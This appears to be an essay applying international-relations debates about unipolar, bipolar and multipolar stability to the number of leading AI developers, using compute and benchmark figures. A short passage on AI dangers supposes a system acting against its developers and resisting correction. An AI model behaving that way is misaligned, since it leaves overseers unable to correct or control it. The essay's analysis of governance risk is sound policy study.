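# Would one, two or many leading AI developers be safest? The debate over polarity and stability

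## The Cold War dispute, its terms and the question for AI

In international relations, polarity is the number of great powers in a system. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about which is the most stable, partly because they use "stable" to mean different things. People who work on AI governance now face a similar question about whether the world would be safer with one leading AI developer, two, or many.

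The Cold War dispute is worth knowing in some detail because its participants had to state their premises about how rivals watch each other, what allies can demand, and what a state does when it sees itself falling behind. Only some of these premises apply to companies building AI, and it is hard to tell which without first knowing what the dispute's terms meant.

### Great powers, anarchy and structure

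A great power is a state so strong that every other leading state must take its actions into account. "Pole" is the general word for an actor of this rank. Europe in 1914 had several great powers, including Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia. From 1945 to 1991 the world had two, the United States and the Soviet Union. Most scholars describe the years that followed as unipolar, with the United States as the only pole, but they disagree about the present.

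Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist and best-known advocate of a two-power world, ranked states by a combined score. According to a reader's notes published in 2021, the score in his 1993 article *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* covered population and territory, natural resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence.

Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, defined anarchy as "the absence of a central monopoly of legitimate force", and this literature uses the word in that sense rather than to mean disorder. A shopkeeper threatened by a neighbour can call the police, and a company can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, but a state has no higher authority to turn to. It can rely only on its own efforts and on whatever alliances it can make (Waltz 2000), which theorists call internal and external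 balancing.

One consequence of anarchy is the security dilemma, in which the steps that make one state safer usually make others less safe. Suppose a state buys weapons purely for defence. Its neighbour cannot be sure of that, so it buys weapons too. The first state then takes the neighbour's purchase as proof that it was right to worry. Waltz concluded that a state of war exists even if every state seeks only its own safety.

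On this point Waltz disagreed with Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation. Morgenthau attributed conflict to competition for scarce goods and a human desire for power, and he often treated the desire as the deeper cause. Waltz thought he could explain the recurrence of war by the arrangement of states, without assuming any such desire. He called this arrangement the structure of the system. Its essential quality, anarchy, persists, but the structure changes when the number of great powers changes. He placed forms of government, ideologies and the characters of leaders at the unit level, meaning the level of the individual state.

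Waltz argued for looking beyond the unit level because states with very different economies, institutions and beliefs have all fought wars, as have tribes and street gangs. Historians also give opposite explanations for different wars. Many blame the First World War on two closely balanced coalitions, while many blame the Second on the failure of states to combine and correct an imbalance. If balance and imbalance can both precede a world war, Waltz reasoned, something else must also be at work. This is a fair reason to look for a further cause, but a weaker reason to think that the cause is the number of great powers, since both wars broke out when there were several and so can't be used to compare that situation with any other number.

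Waltz modeled this kind of theory on the economics of markets. An economist can predict a good deal about how a firm will behave from whether it has one competitor or fifty, without interviewing its managers. A structural theorist tries to do the same for states. Such a theory can identify only tendencies, such as how often to expect wars under a given structure. Explaining why a particular war broke out is work for historians.

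### Two articles in one year

Before 1964 the standard view was that several great powers keep the peace better than two. The idea came from classical balance-of-power theory, which holds that when one state grows too strong, others combine against it. More great powers make more combinations possible. Morgenthau's textbook *Politics Among Nations* was one of the main statements of the theory. In 1957 the political scientist Morton Kaplan, who treated international relations as a set of formal systems, turned the theory into explicit rules. The abstract of *International Subsystems*, a later study of the question, attributes to Kaplan the view that multipolar systems are more stable than bipolar ones.

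In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer defended the traditional view that multipolar systems are more stable. They called the link between the number of actors and stability one of the most widely accepted ideas in the field, and added a new argument for it, based on how a state must divide its attention as the number of other actors grows. Their conclusion was more guarded than later summaries suggest. They wrote that even multipolar systems destroy themselves in the long run, but that tight bipolar systems, in which most states belong to one of two opposed blocs, appeared substantially less stable in both the short run and the long. A move from the two blocs of the early 1950s towards several independent powers might therefore give mankind time to find a more dependable basis for world order, provided that governments could slow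 or control the spread of nuclear weapons.

A few months later, Waltz (1964) argued the opposite in the journal *Daedalus*. *The Stability of a Bipolar World* held that a world with two great powers is the most stable, since each has only one serious rival to watch and neither depends on its allies for survival. Waltz pointed to the relative peace since the Second World War, but this was thin evidence. It was a single case, then nineteen years old, and nuclear weapons had existed throughout, so the effect of having two powers was hard to separate from the effect of the bomb.

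Neither article argued for a single dominant power. Other writers took that third position, which gained most of its support after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### What each side meant by "stable"

Deutsch and Singer defined stability as a probability. For the system as a whole, it is the probability that the system retains all its essential characteristics, no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur. For a single nation, it is the probability of keeping its independence and territory without any significant chance of having to fight a "war for survival". They distinguished this from the definition used by Lewis Fry Richardson, the British mathematician who modelled arms races, in which a system was stable if it would return to equilibrium. By that definition, a system could be stable even while every country's military spending rose, so long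 as the spending rose consistently.

In 1964 Waltz used "stability" to mean both the durability of the system and the peacefulness of adjustments within it. By the time of his main theoretical book, *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he had dropped peace from the definition and counted a system as stable if there was no consequential change in the number of principal parties.

| Definition | What must hold | Does a large war count against stability? | Can a world with one dominant power be stable? |
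|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and Singer | The system keeps its essential features, no nation becomes dominant, most members survive, no large war | Yes, always | No, on the natural reading |
| Waltz, 1964 | The system lasts and adjusts peacefully | Yes | Yes, if it lasts and stays peaceful |
| Waltz, 1979 | No consequential change in the number of principal parties | Only if the war changes that number | Yes, for as long as there is only one |

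These definitions lead to different conclusions about Europe in the centuries before 1945. Europe nearly always had several great powers, which made it a very stable system by the 1979 definition. But those powers fought each other repeatedly, which counts heavily against the system's stability by either 1964 definition.

Waltz drew this distinction in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, written after the Soviet collapse. According to the reader's notes, he now described the multipolar world as prone to war but extremely stable, because almost anything except the Second World War could happen to it and still leave several great powers. The bipolar world was more peaceful but less stable. In 1964 he had treated peace as part of stability, but in 1993 he considered the more warlike system the more stable one. The notes do not record him explicitly admitting that he had earlier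 confused stability with peace.

The revision also narrows the original dispute. Waltz in 1993, like Deutsch and Singer in 1964, thought that a system of several powers outlasts a system of two. They still disagreed about whether a system of several powers also produces fewer large wars.

A definition can do more than blur a comparison. It can decide the result in advance. The four conditions of Deutsch and Singer form a joint probability, which can be no larger than the probability of its least likely part:

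P(stable) ≤ P(no single nation becomes dominant)

If one nation already dominates, the right-hand side is zero, and so is the left. Even a century of unbroken peace under one dominant power, with the smaller states living safely, would score zero. One could argue that a nation that is dominant at the start never "becomes" dominant. That reading fits the wording, but it would defeat the condition's evident purpose, which is to treat dominance as a failure of the system.

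There may be good reasons to regard dominance as a failure, since a small state might prefer some risk of war to certain subordination. But that is a value judgement, and if it is built into the definition of stability, the low ranking of unipolarity is not a finding about war. Waltz's narrow definition has a smaller bias in the other direction, because a lasting tyranny over the other states would count as stable.

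It is safer to ask separately how long an arrangement's structure lasts, whether its members survive, and whether they fight major wars. An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another, and calling it "stable" doesn't specify which.

### The question for AI

For AI, the counterpart of a great power is a leading developer, a company or state project whose best AI system is the most capable in existence or close to it. The number of leading developers depends partly on whether companies from the same country count separately. The question is whether one, two or many such developers would be safest as they approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans.

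The comparison with states is attractive because rival developers, like states, watch each other, fear falling behind, and may read a competitor's precaution as a bid for advantage. Waltz himself compared states with firms, but he did so to compare two kinds of theory and was careful to keep firms and states distinct, so his comparison supports treating developers like states less than it may seem to.

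The largest difference is anarchy, the absence of any authority above the competitors. Two AI companies in the same country live under a government that can fine them, inspect them, break them up or force them to merge, and they can expect courts to enforce their contracts. Two governments with AI projects have no such authority above them. Two companies in rival countries fall in between, because each answers to a government but no authority stands above both governments. Any premise that rests on anarchy therefore transfers well to competing states and poorly to companies in the same country.

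Waltz also assumed that the units of the system want at least to survive, which is reasonable for states. But a company's investors may be content to sell it, and its researchers can leave for a competitor and continue the same work. The end of a leading developer therefore need not be the catastrophe that the end of a state usually is.

Another limit of Deutsch and Singer's argument, which they acknowledged, is that it took no account of radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons. Advanced AI might bring about such a change. The number of poles and their weapons would then change together, and a theory that treats weapons as fixed while the number of poles varies would be a poor guide.

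The dangers also differ. In 1964 both sides worried above all about a large war. AI poses at least four dangers, and the number of developers that best reduces one may be the worst for reducing another.

Loss of control is an outcome in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and humans cannot correct it. Cold War theorists had no equivalent to consider, because a missile cannot resist its owner. The number of developers could affect this risk. A developer with a close rival has a reason to shorten its testing, and each additional developer is another that could lose control of a system. But a sole developer has no competitor to notice its mistakes or demonstrate a safer method. Models and evidence are needed to determine how much rivalry shortens testing and whether more rivals make the problem worse, which is not obvious.

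War between states is the danger closest to the original debate. AI adds the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chose to. A government that expects a rival to gain this advantage soon may consider sabotage or attack while it still can. Once a single project is far ahead and everyone accepts its lead, there may be little left to fight over, but the period in which it is pulling ahead could be the most dangerous. The risk of war therefore depends on the transition as well as on how many developers remain at the end.

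A world with many developers looks worst when the concern is misuse by third parties, such as a criminal group or terrorist cell that buys, steals or downloads a capable system and uses it to break into computers or design a pathogen. If several developers have equally capable systems, the attacker needs to get past only the least careful one. One developer could in principle restrict access more tightly, though it would also be a single, very valuable target for theft. Of the two 1964 articles, Deutsch and Singer's comes closer to this problem, because they favoured more independent powers but hoped that fewer of them would have nuclear weapons.

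Concentration of power reverses the ranking again. The fear is that the people who direct an AI project, in a company or a government, could use it to free themselves from voters, courts and competitors. An obedient system would serve them better than a disobedient one. A single developer is the worst case almost by definition, and the existence of other developers is the most direct check on it. Deutsch and Singer included this concern in their definition of stability, which requires that no nation be dominant.

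Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about how many leading developers would be safest. Someone who thinks loss of control is the most likely catastrophe may accept a monopoly, while someone who fears an entrenched ruling group would reject it. Neither is mistaken about polarity, because they are weighing different dangers. Calling their preferred outcomes "stable" would hide this difference.

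### A durable monopoly with a reckless owner

Stability does not guarantee safety. A single developer could lead the world by several years, with no competitor able to catch up, no government willing to intervene and no prospect of war. With nobody to race, its managers would have time to test their systems thoroughly, but if they were careless they could still release each new system with hardly any testing.

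This arrangement is stable by the 1979 definition, because there is one principal party and that will not change. It is also stable by Waltz's 1964 definition, because it lasts and nobody fights. Deutsch and Singer would not call it stable, but their reason would be the monopoly. They would reach the same verdict if the developer had scrupulous management, even though the risk of losing control of an AI system would be much lower.

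A defender of the word might answer that the monopoly only seems stable, because a careless developer will sooner or later have an accident that ends it. This is true of some accidents, but the instability would become clear only after the harm, too late to help anyone decide whether to allow the monopoly. An accident also need not end the monopoly. A released system might kill a great many people and leave its developer as far ahead as before.

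The reverse is also possible. A dozen careful developers might overtake one another every few months, with some going bankrupt and newcomers replacing them. Such a system would be highly unstable by the 1979 standard if the number of leaders kept changing in ways that mattered. It might still be much safer than the monopoly.

Carelessness is a unit-level property, and Waltz deliberately left such properties out when he compared systems by their number of great powers. He could defend the omission by pointing out that states suffer if they ignore competitive pressure, so over time they come to behave alike, whatever their leaders are like. A monopolist has no competitors to discipline it. When there are fewer developers, more depends on the character of the people who run them, and we can learn less from the number alone.

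## What counts as a pole, and how many AI developers qualify

On Waltz's combined score, a country with plenty of oil and little else would not count as a great power. Deciding where the list of great powers ended took judgement, but this caused little trouble during the Cold War because the United States and the Soviet Union were so far ahead of everyone else. The AI industry has no such obvious gap. In 2026 one can defend a count of one, two, three or eight poles, depending on what one measures and how far behind the leader an actor can be and still qualify.

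### Measuring concentration

Researchers who wanted to test theories of polarity against history needed a number rather than a judgement. They expressed each great power's capabilities as a share of the total for all the great powers, and then summarised how unequal the shares were. James Lee Ray and J. David Singer, Deutsch's co-author from 1964, gave their names to the usual index. For n powers,

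CON = √[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where s is a power's share and Σs² is the sum of all the squared shares. When all the powers are equal, this sum takes its smallest value, 1/n. When one power holds everything, the sum is 1. The rest of the formula rescales the result so that it runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 for complete dominance.

The same sum gives the effective number of poles, 1/Σs², which is easier to interpret. Five equal powers make five effective poles. If one takes share from the others, the effective number falls towards one.

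Suppose five powers hold 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the total. Their squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.285. The effective number of poles is 1/0.285, or about 3.5, which means power is about as concentrated as it would be among three and a half equal powers. CON is √(0.085/0.8), or about 0.33.

Either figure can mislead on its own. Two equal superpowers have a CON of 0, the same as five equal powers. If a researcher adds three negligible states to the list of two superpowers, CON rises to about 0.61, although nothing in the world has changed. The effective number stays at two when those states are added, but it would also be about two if one giant held 70 per cent of the total and many very small actors shared the rest. Waltz's argument is about two equal rivals and doesn't apply to that case.

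It therefore helps to look at the largest shares directly. In *Bipolarity and War* (1984), the political scientist Frank Wayman used the combined share of the two strongest powers alongside CON, and classed a system as relatively bipolar when those two held more than half of all great-power capabilities. This test is lenient, since two of five equal powers already hold 40 per cent, and the top two in the example above hold 70 per cent despite its 3.5 effective poles.

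### Companies, countries and chip designers

For AI developers, the closest thing to a national capability score is compute, the computing power they use to train and run their models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five developers used in December 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.62 million.

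These amounts are 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10 per cent of the group's total, which gives 4.5 effective poles and a CON of 0.17. The five are considerably more equal than the powers in the invented example. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. But even with DeepMind at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom of theirs, there would be about 3.6 effective poles. The group is bipolar by Wayman's test, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind together have 54 per cent, but it would be odd to call it that when Anthropic has two-thirds as much compute as the leader.

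A bigger problem is that all five are part of American companies, and adding Chinese developers would raise the effective number. The ranking may also have changed since December 2025, because Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Counting countries gives a very different result. Customs records suggest that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The effective number of poles is then 1.8 if a single country holds the remaining 18 per cent, and 1.9 if many small holders do. CON is more sensitive to how the remainder is divided, at 0.58 if the rest of the world counts as one actor and 0.71 if it counts as eighteen countries with 1 per cent each.

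| What is counted | Largest share | Effective poles | CON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five powers in the invented example | 40% | 3.5 | 0.33 |
| Five developers, by compute used | 28% | 4.5 | 0.17 |
| All countries, by compute located there | 72% | 1.8 to 1.9 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| The United States and China only | 88% | 1.3 | 0.76 |

On compute alone, the world of states is closer to unipolar than to bipolar, even though the effective number is just under two. One country has seven times as much compute as its nearest rival, and smuggling does not close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. Even if the 10 per cent figure for China leaves out all of these chips, including them would raise its share only to about 15 per cent. People who call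 the world bipolar are relying on China's other strengths, including the quality of its models.

The supply chain is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so there are fewer than 2.8 effective poles among chip designers, however the others divide the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Manufacturing is almost a monopoly, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip.

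What counts as a pole depends on who makes the decision being studied. A company decides how long to test a model before releasing it, so a study of rushed testing should count companies. Governments decide whether to sabotage a foreign project or go to war over it. Nvidia, or the government that licenses its exports, has some say in who can compete.

### Distance from the frontier

A developer can have a lot of compute without having a good model. Wayman reported a similar objection to measuring national power by economic output and military spending, which critics said a state may or may not convert into influence. One reply was that these resources at least predict how powerful people believe a country to be. Compute is a similarly indirect measure of an AI developer's power, so it is worth checking against the performance of the developer's models.

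The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The scale is arbitrary, with OpenAI's GPT-5 fixed at 150, but Epoch AI considers differences between scores meaningful. Epoch AI calculated that the highest score has risen by about 14 points per year since September 2024, so a 7-point gap represents roughly six months of progress.

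GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 more leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held first place for a median of about seven weeks. The ranking looks very unsettled, with no developer secure enough to count as the only pole.

But the 17 changes are changes of model, and OpenAI often overtook itself. Of the 17 record-setting models in Epoch AI's list of scores over the same period, OpenAI made twelve, Anthropic three and Google two. First place passed from one company to another only nine times. From September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI had the highest-scoring released model for all but about six weeks. Someone who read only the median tenure would think the lead was unstable, but a Waltzian would see one persistent leader.

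The leader's margin was often too small to matter, however. Epoch AI counted any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. In that analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but in Epoch AI's more recent scores, Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 points. The uncertainty around each score was several points wide, so it is more sensible to call the two companies level.

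A count of leading developers therefore needs a cut-off, and the number that qualify depends heavily on where it is set. The table below uses each company's best score among models released by 2 August 2026, and converts months into points at 14 points per year.

| Permitted distance behind the top score | Developers that qualify | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Three months (3.5 points) | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
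| Six months (7 points) | The above, with Moonshot and Alibaba | 4 |
| Eight months (9.3 points) | The above, with Google, DeepSeek, Meta and SpaceXAI | 8 |

Two of the four developers within six months are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157, which OpenAI had passed about four months earlier. Google, second in compute, came fifth and had not released a record-setting model since November 2025. One strong release could put it back at the top, which is a good reason not to define a pole by one month's scores.

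The Chinese developers may also be further behind than these scores imply. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, and Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* measured how long open-weight models took to match an earlier frontier score. The average across all subjects was four months since January 2026, up from three months in the period to October 2025. The average gap in points was 8, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace. On cybersecurity tests, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed frontier, according to Epoch AI.

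If we follow Waltz and require strength in every area, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the most defensible list of leading developers. They are the only companies that have held first place since GPT-4, and they used the most compute in December 2025. Moonshot and Alibaba have impressive models, but Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Meta and SpaceXAI have plenty of compute but have yet to lead. That makes three leading companies, with at least five more developers within about eight months of the frontier. This count covers only released models, so a developer that kept its best system private could already be well ahead.

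### Power polarity and cluster polarity

Two systems can have the same number of great powers and the same distribution of strength but differ in who sides with whom. Wayman thought this was why Waltz, on one side, and Deutsch and Singer, on the other, had partly been arguing about different things. He separated power polarity, which describes how capabilities are distributed, from cluster polarity, which describes how states group into friendly and hostile camps.

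Wayman calls a system power bipolar when two hostile powers are so much stronger than everyone else that they can defend themselves without help, and power multipolar when capabilities are more evenly spread. A system is cluster bipolar when nearly all states belong to one of two hostile camps, and cluster multipolar when there are many intermediaries and states that oppose each other on one issue cooperate on another. Either kind of power polarity can occur with either kind of cluster polarity, and Wayman found an example of each combination in twentieth-century Europe.

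| | Two hostile camps (cluster bipolar) | Many cross-cutting ties (cluster multipolar) |
|---|---|---|
| Two dominant powers (power bipolar) | The early 1950s | The early 1970s |
| Several comparable powers (power multipolar) | The Second World War | The years between the First World War and Hitler's rise |

To measure clustering, Wayman treated a group of major powers as one bloc if each had a defence pact with all the others. He then divided the number of blocs and unattached powers by the number of major powers. If three of five powers form a bloc, the bloc and the two unattached powers make three poles, and the ratio is 0.6. Between 1815 and 1965 this ratio had almost no correlation (0.01) with the share of capabilities held by the top two powers. He argued that the two kinds of polarity, one based on alliances and the other on capabilities, also have opposite effects on war.

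American AI companies belong in the lower right of the table, with several comparable powers and many cross-cutting ties. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google, which competes with it through Google DeepMind. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. These are commercial arrangements rather than defence pacts, but they make it hard to sort the companies into opposing camps. Wayman's scheme also assumes that the powers are hostile. He used "unipolar" only for systems whose members do not fear one another, whatever their relative strength. Companies that compete for customers under the same courts might therefore be unipolar in his sense but multipolar in the usual one.

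States are harder to classify. The United States and China together have about 82 per cent of AI compute, which easily passes Wayman's numerical test. But neither country meets his fuller definition, under which a dominant power needs no help. American developers depend on a foundry in Taiwan. China makes some of its own chips, but Epoch AI estimates that the country is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply.

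Scientific ties between countries are useful evidence about the camps. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, along with later work citing them. It compared the number of joint papers and citations between each pair of countries with the number expected if countries chose partners at random, given how much each collaborates and cites overall. Collaboration between American and Chinese researchers grew in absolute terms but fell further and further below the expected level. In the last five years of the data, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17.

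Gallo and colleagues also found many countries between the two poles. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, but France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. This pattern resembles Europe in the early 1970s more than in the early 1950s. But co-authorship is a weak guide to political alignment. South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States, though both rely on American support for their security. The co-authored papers also predate the American restrictions on chip exports to China that began in October 2022, which may since have pushed countries to choose between the two.

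### How developers differ from great powers

An AI developer's rank can depend on a decision by its own or a foreign government, whereas a great power's rank depends mostly on resources inside its own borders. For example, American export controls limit how far Huawei can increase its chip production, and so how much compute its Chinese customers can buy. The American government could also directly reduce the number of poles by combining the main projects into one, as some have proposed.

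Companies can also leave the list without any conflict. SpaceX's purchase of xAI did not remove a competitor, but a similar deal between two leading developers would reduce the count by one. States have occasionally merged by agreement, but great powers have hardly ever done so. Developers can also go bankrupt, which has no close parallel among great powers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. A developer with bills on that scale could fall out of the top rank because investors stopped funding it, even if its models were still among the best.

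Much of a developer's strength lies in staff who can leave and files that a thief can copy. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which within a few years was competing with OpenAI for first place. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, would have an equally capable model at once, and the victim would still have its own. A state can't copy another state's territory, population or army in this way. The thief would need enough chips to run the model and enough skilled people to improve it, so one theft might not create a lasting pole. Still, the number of actors with a frontier model could rise overnight, whereas a new great power usually takes decades to emerge.

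Shared suppliers weaken the comparison further, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimated that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and most of that was outside the leading laboratories' control. A developer trying to catch up may therefore have to rent chips from the company it hopes to overtake. Microsoft and Amazon own far more chips than most developers, but their own AI laboratories are much less advanced than those of Google and Meta, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. They would count as poles if companies were ranked by the chips they own, but not if they were ranked by their models.

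Rivals can also own parts of one another. Google is an investor in Anthropic as well as its supplier and competitor, so it gains something when Anthropic does well. They are still rivals, since Google would presumably gain more from winning outright, but its stake weakens the assumption that one pole's gain is another's loss. The stake also gives Google a financial reason to keep a competitor in business, which no great power had during the Cold War.

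## Waltz's argument that two powers are safest

Waltz argued that a world of two powers is safest. He first made the argument in 1964, expanded it in *Theory of International Politics* in 1979, and restated it in 1988 with an important concession about nuclear weapons. He expected the two powers to be hostile, and thought that under the right conditions their hostility would make them careful. His argument was about rivals like the United States and the Soviet Union, and the United States gained almost nothing from Soviet success. AI developers can have a stake in a rival's success, as Google does when it profits from Anthropic doing well.

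### The premises of 1964

Waltz began by arguing that a world with only two great powers has no peripheries. A gain for one looks like a loss for the other wherever it happens, and no third power is strong enough to respond. When several powers share the world, each can treat a distant upheaval as somebody else's concern. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, could describe the crisis over Czechoslovakia as a quarrel among faraway people of whom the British knew nothing. Waltz pointed out that President Truman could not say the same of Korea when war broke out there in 1950. In a two-power world, an expanding state therefore meets resistance before it is strong enough to threaten everyone.

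Waltz also thought that competition between two powers becomes wider and more intense. The two powers compare their economic growth and technology as well as their armies. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Americans worried about their schools as well as their missiles. Waltz saw an advantage in this wider competition, because a state that tracks every source of its rival's strength is unlikely to fall far behind without noticing, and it can usually catch up by spending money at home.

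His third premise was that constant pressure and repeated crises teach caution. A crisis happens when one state tries to change something and another is determined to stop it, so a world without crises may be one in which nobody is resisting. Waltz described the early Cold War as a chain of responses by each side to the other. Communist guerrillas in Greece prompted the Truman Doctrine, an American promise to help governments resist communism. Tighter Soviet control of Eastern Europe led to the Marshall Plan and the Atlantic alliance, and Western plans for a West German government led to the Soviet blockade of Berlin. None of these started a war between the two powers, and each gave their leaders practice in judging what the other side would tolerate. Waltz found it striking that two countries with isolationist traditions, little diplomatic experience and a reputation for impulsiveness had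 been cautious whenever it mattered most.

The last premise was that the two powers are so much stronger than everyone else that they can survive the loss of an ally. Waltz's example was China, the world's most populous country. The United States lost it as an ally when the Communists won in 1949, and the Soviet Union lost it about a decade later when China's leaders broke with Moscow. Neither loss changed the balance between the two powers much, because most of their strength lay within their own borders.

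### What Waltz added in 1979

Waltz later explained this last point by arguing that a superpower relies mainly on internal balancing, or building up its own strength, whereas one of several equal powers has to look for allies. He considered internal balancing more reliable because a government is less likely to misjudge one rival's strength than the strength and loyalty of a whole coalition. Five powers can divide into two opposing camps in 15 ways, and in many more if some stay neutral, while two powers can face each other in only one.

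Dependence on allies also restricts what a state can do. In a system of several powers, a state has to please its current allies and avoid offending potential ones. Waltz contrasted this with the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt and tried to present their American ally with a fait accompli. The United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do so because they needed American protection far more than it needed theirs.

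Waltz also drew on the economics of markets with few firms. Established firms in such markets tend to last because entry is expensive, and a small number of competitors can more easily watch one another closely and come to an understanding. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, quote his claim that relative size is the most important factor in a firm's survival. Waltz concluded that having few great powers is better than having many, and that two is best.

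The comparison supports his claim about durability better than his claim about peace. Economists have long known that two firms with nearly identical products can fight a price war as fierce as any among ten. If the two firms compete less, their customers may be worse off. Waltz asked what is good for the competitors, which made sense because they were states containing a large share of the people he was concerned about. The question is less suited to AI companies, since nearly everyone they affect is outside them.

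The most important addition was a comparison of the mistakes each system encourages. When there are several powers, the typical danger is miscalculation, as governments misjudge who threatens them, who will help, and how far they can go before others unite against them. Two powers are more likely to overreact, each answering every move by the other, even those that hardly matter. Waltz thought miscalculation was worse because it can let events build up to a war between great powers. He thought overreaction would at worst waste money on unnecessary arms and perhaps lead to limited wars.

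### Miscalculation in 1914 and the 1930s

Waltz's examples of miscalculation were the two world wars, in which governments made opposite mistakes. Christensen and Snyder call the mistake of 1914 chain-ganging, in which a state follows a reckless ally into war because it could not survive the ally's defeat. They call the mistake of the 1930s buck-passing, in which a state leaves others to stop an aggressor.

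The great powers of 1914 belonged to two alliances of roughly equal members. "If Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow," Waltz wrote, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. Russia had the same reason to follow France. Any member could commit its partners to a war, but no member could control the others.

Christensen and Snyder trace how these ties tightened. Russia gave France only tepid support in 1911, when France and Germany confronted each other over Morocco. French leaders came to worry more about Russia abandoning them in a war with Germany than about having to fight over Russia's quarrels in the Balkans. Russian staff officers had resisted promising France a hasty attack on Germany, but changed their minds when they began to expect the war in the west to be decided very quickly. If France lost, Germany could turn east at full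 strength. In August 1914 Russia therefore invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising, and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

In the 1930s the same powers waited for one another to act. Stalin said in 1939 that the Soviet Union would not take risks for other countries' benefit, and he expected France and Britain to hold out against Germany for a long time. France refused to fight without Britain, and Britain wanted to contribute as little as it safely could.

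Waiting allowed Germany to grow stronger. According to Christensen and Snyder, Hitler would have needed most of his army to conquer Czechoslovakia in September 1938, which would have left France with a seven-to-one advantage in the west. Germany had completed only 5 per cent of its western fortifications. By the time France and Britain declared war a year later, Germany had increased its bunkers there from 517 to 11,283 and its available divisions in the west from 8 to 35. It had also gained Czechoslovakia's arms industry. By 1941, 40 per cent of German steel production came from outside the country's 1937 borders.

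Waltz could use both cases because he wanted only to show that a system of several powers is prone to error. But his theory allows for either too much commitment or too little, which is a serious weakness for anyone trying to predict what a particular state will do. Europe had several great powers before both wars, so the number of powers cannot explain why they behaved so differently before one war than before the other.

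Christensen and Snyder's solution was to add leaders' beliefs about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Leaders who expect quick conquests must rescue an ally at once or lose it, while those who expect a long stalemate can let others fight first. European leaders expected quick conquests in 1914 and a stalemate in the late 1930s, and they were almost exactly wrong both times. Another explanation they considered was ideological distrust between France and the Soviet Union, but Christensen and Snyder rejected it because republican France had allied closely with tsarist Russia before 1914 despite equally obvious ideological differences.

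Some of these beliefs may have been excuses. During the Munich crisis of 1938, the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that an attack on Germany's western defences would be a "modernized Somme", but he told Chamberlain that a joint attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder accept that the wish to pass the buck sometimes shaped French estimates rather than following from them, but they maintain that French leaders did believe France and Britain together could hold off a German attack.

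The example of 1914 is also disputed. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War? (2011)* draws on research into how allies restrain one another and on newer histories of the war's origins to argue that chain-ganging did not cause the war. Some of Christensen and Snyder's own evidence also fits poorly with the usual account, in which allies dragged one another into war. When Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army in 1912, the French defence minister urged Russia forward, complaining to the Russian military attaché that Russia's response was too weak. If the critics are right, Waltz's case that having several powers is dangerous rests mainly on the 1930s.

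Even that case doesn't show that several powers will usually make such mistakes. Christensen and Snyder point out that Europe also had several great powers in the 1880s and avoided both errors, perhaps because each of Germany's potential opponents looked too well defended to conquer. Leaders' beliefs about the chances of a quick victory may have mattered as much as the number of powers.

### The tension between vigilance and indifference

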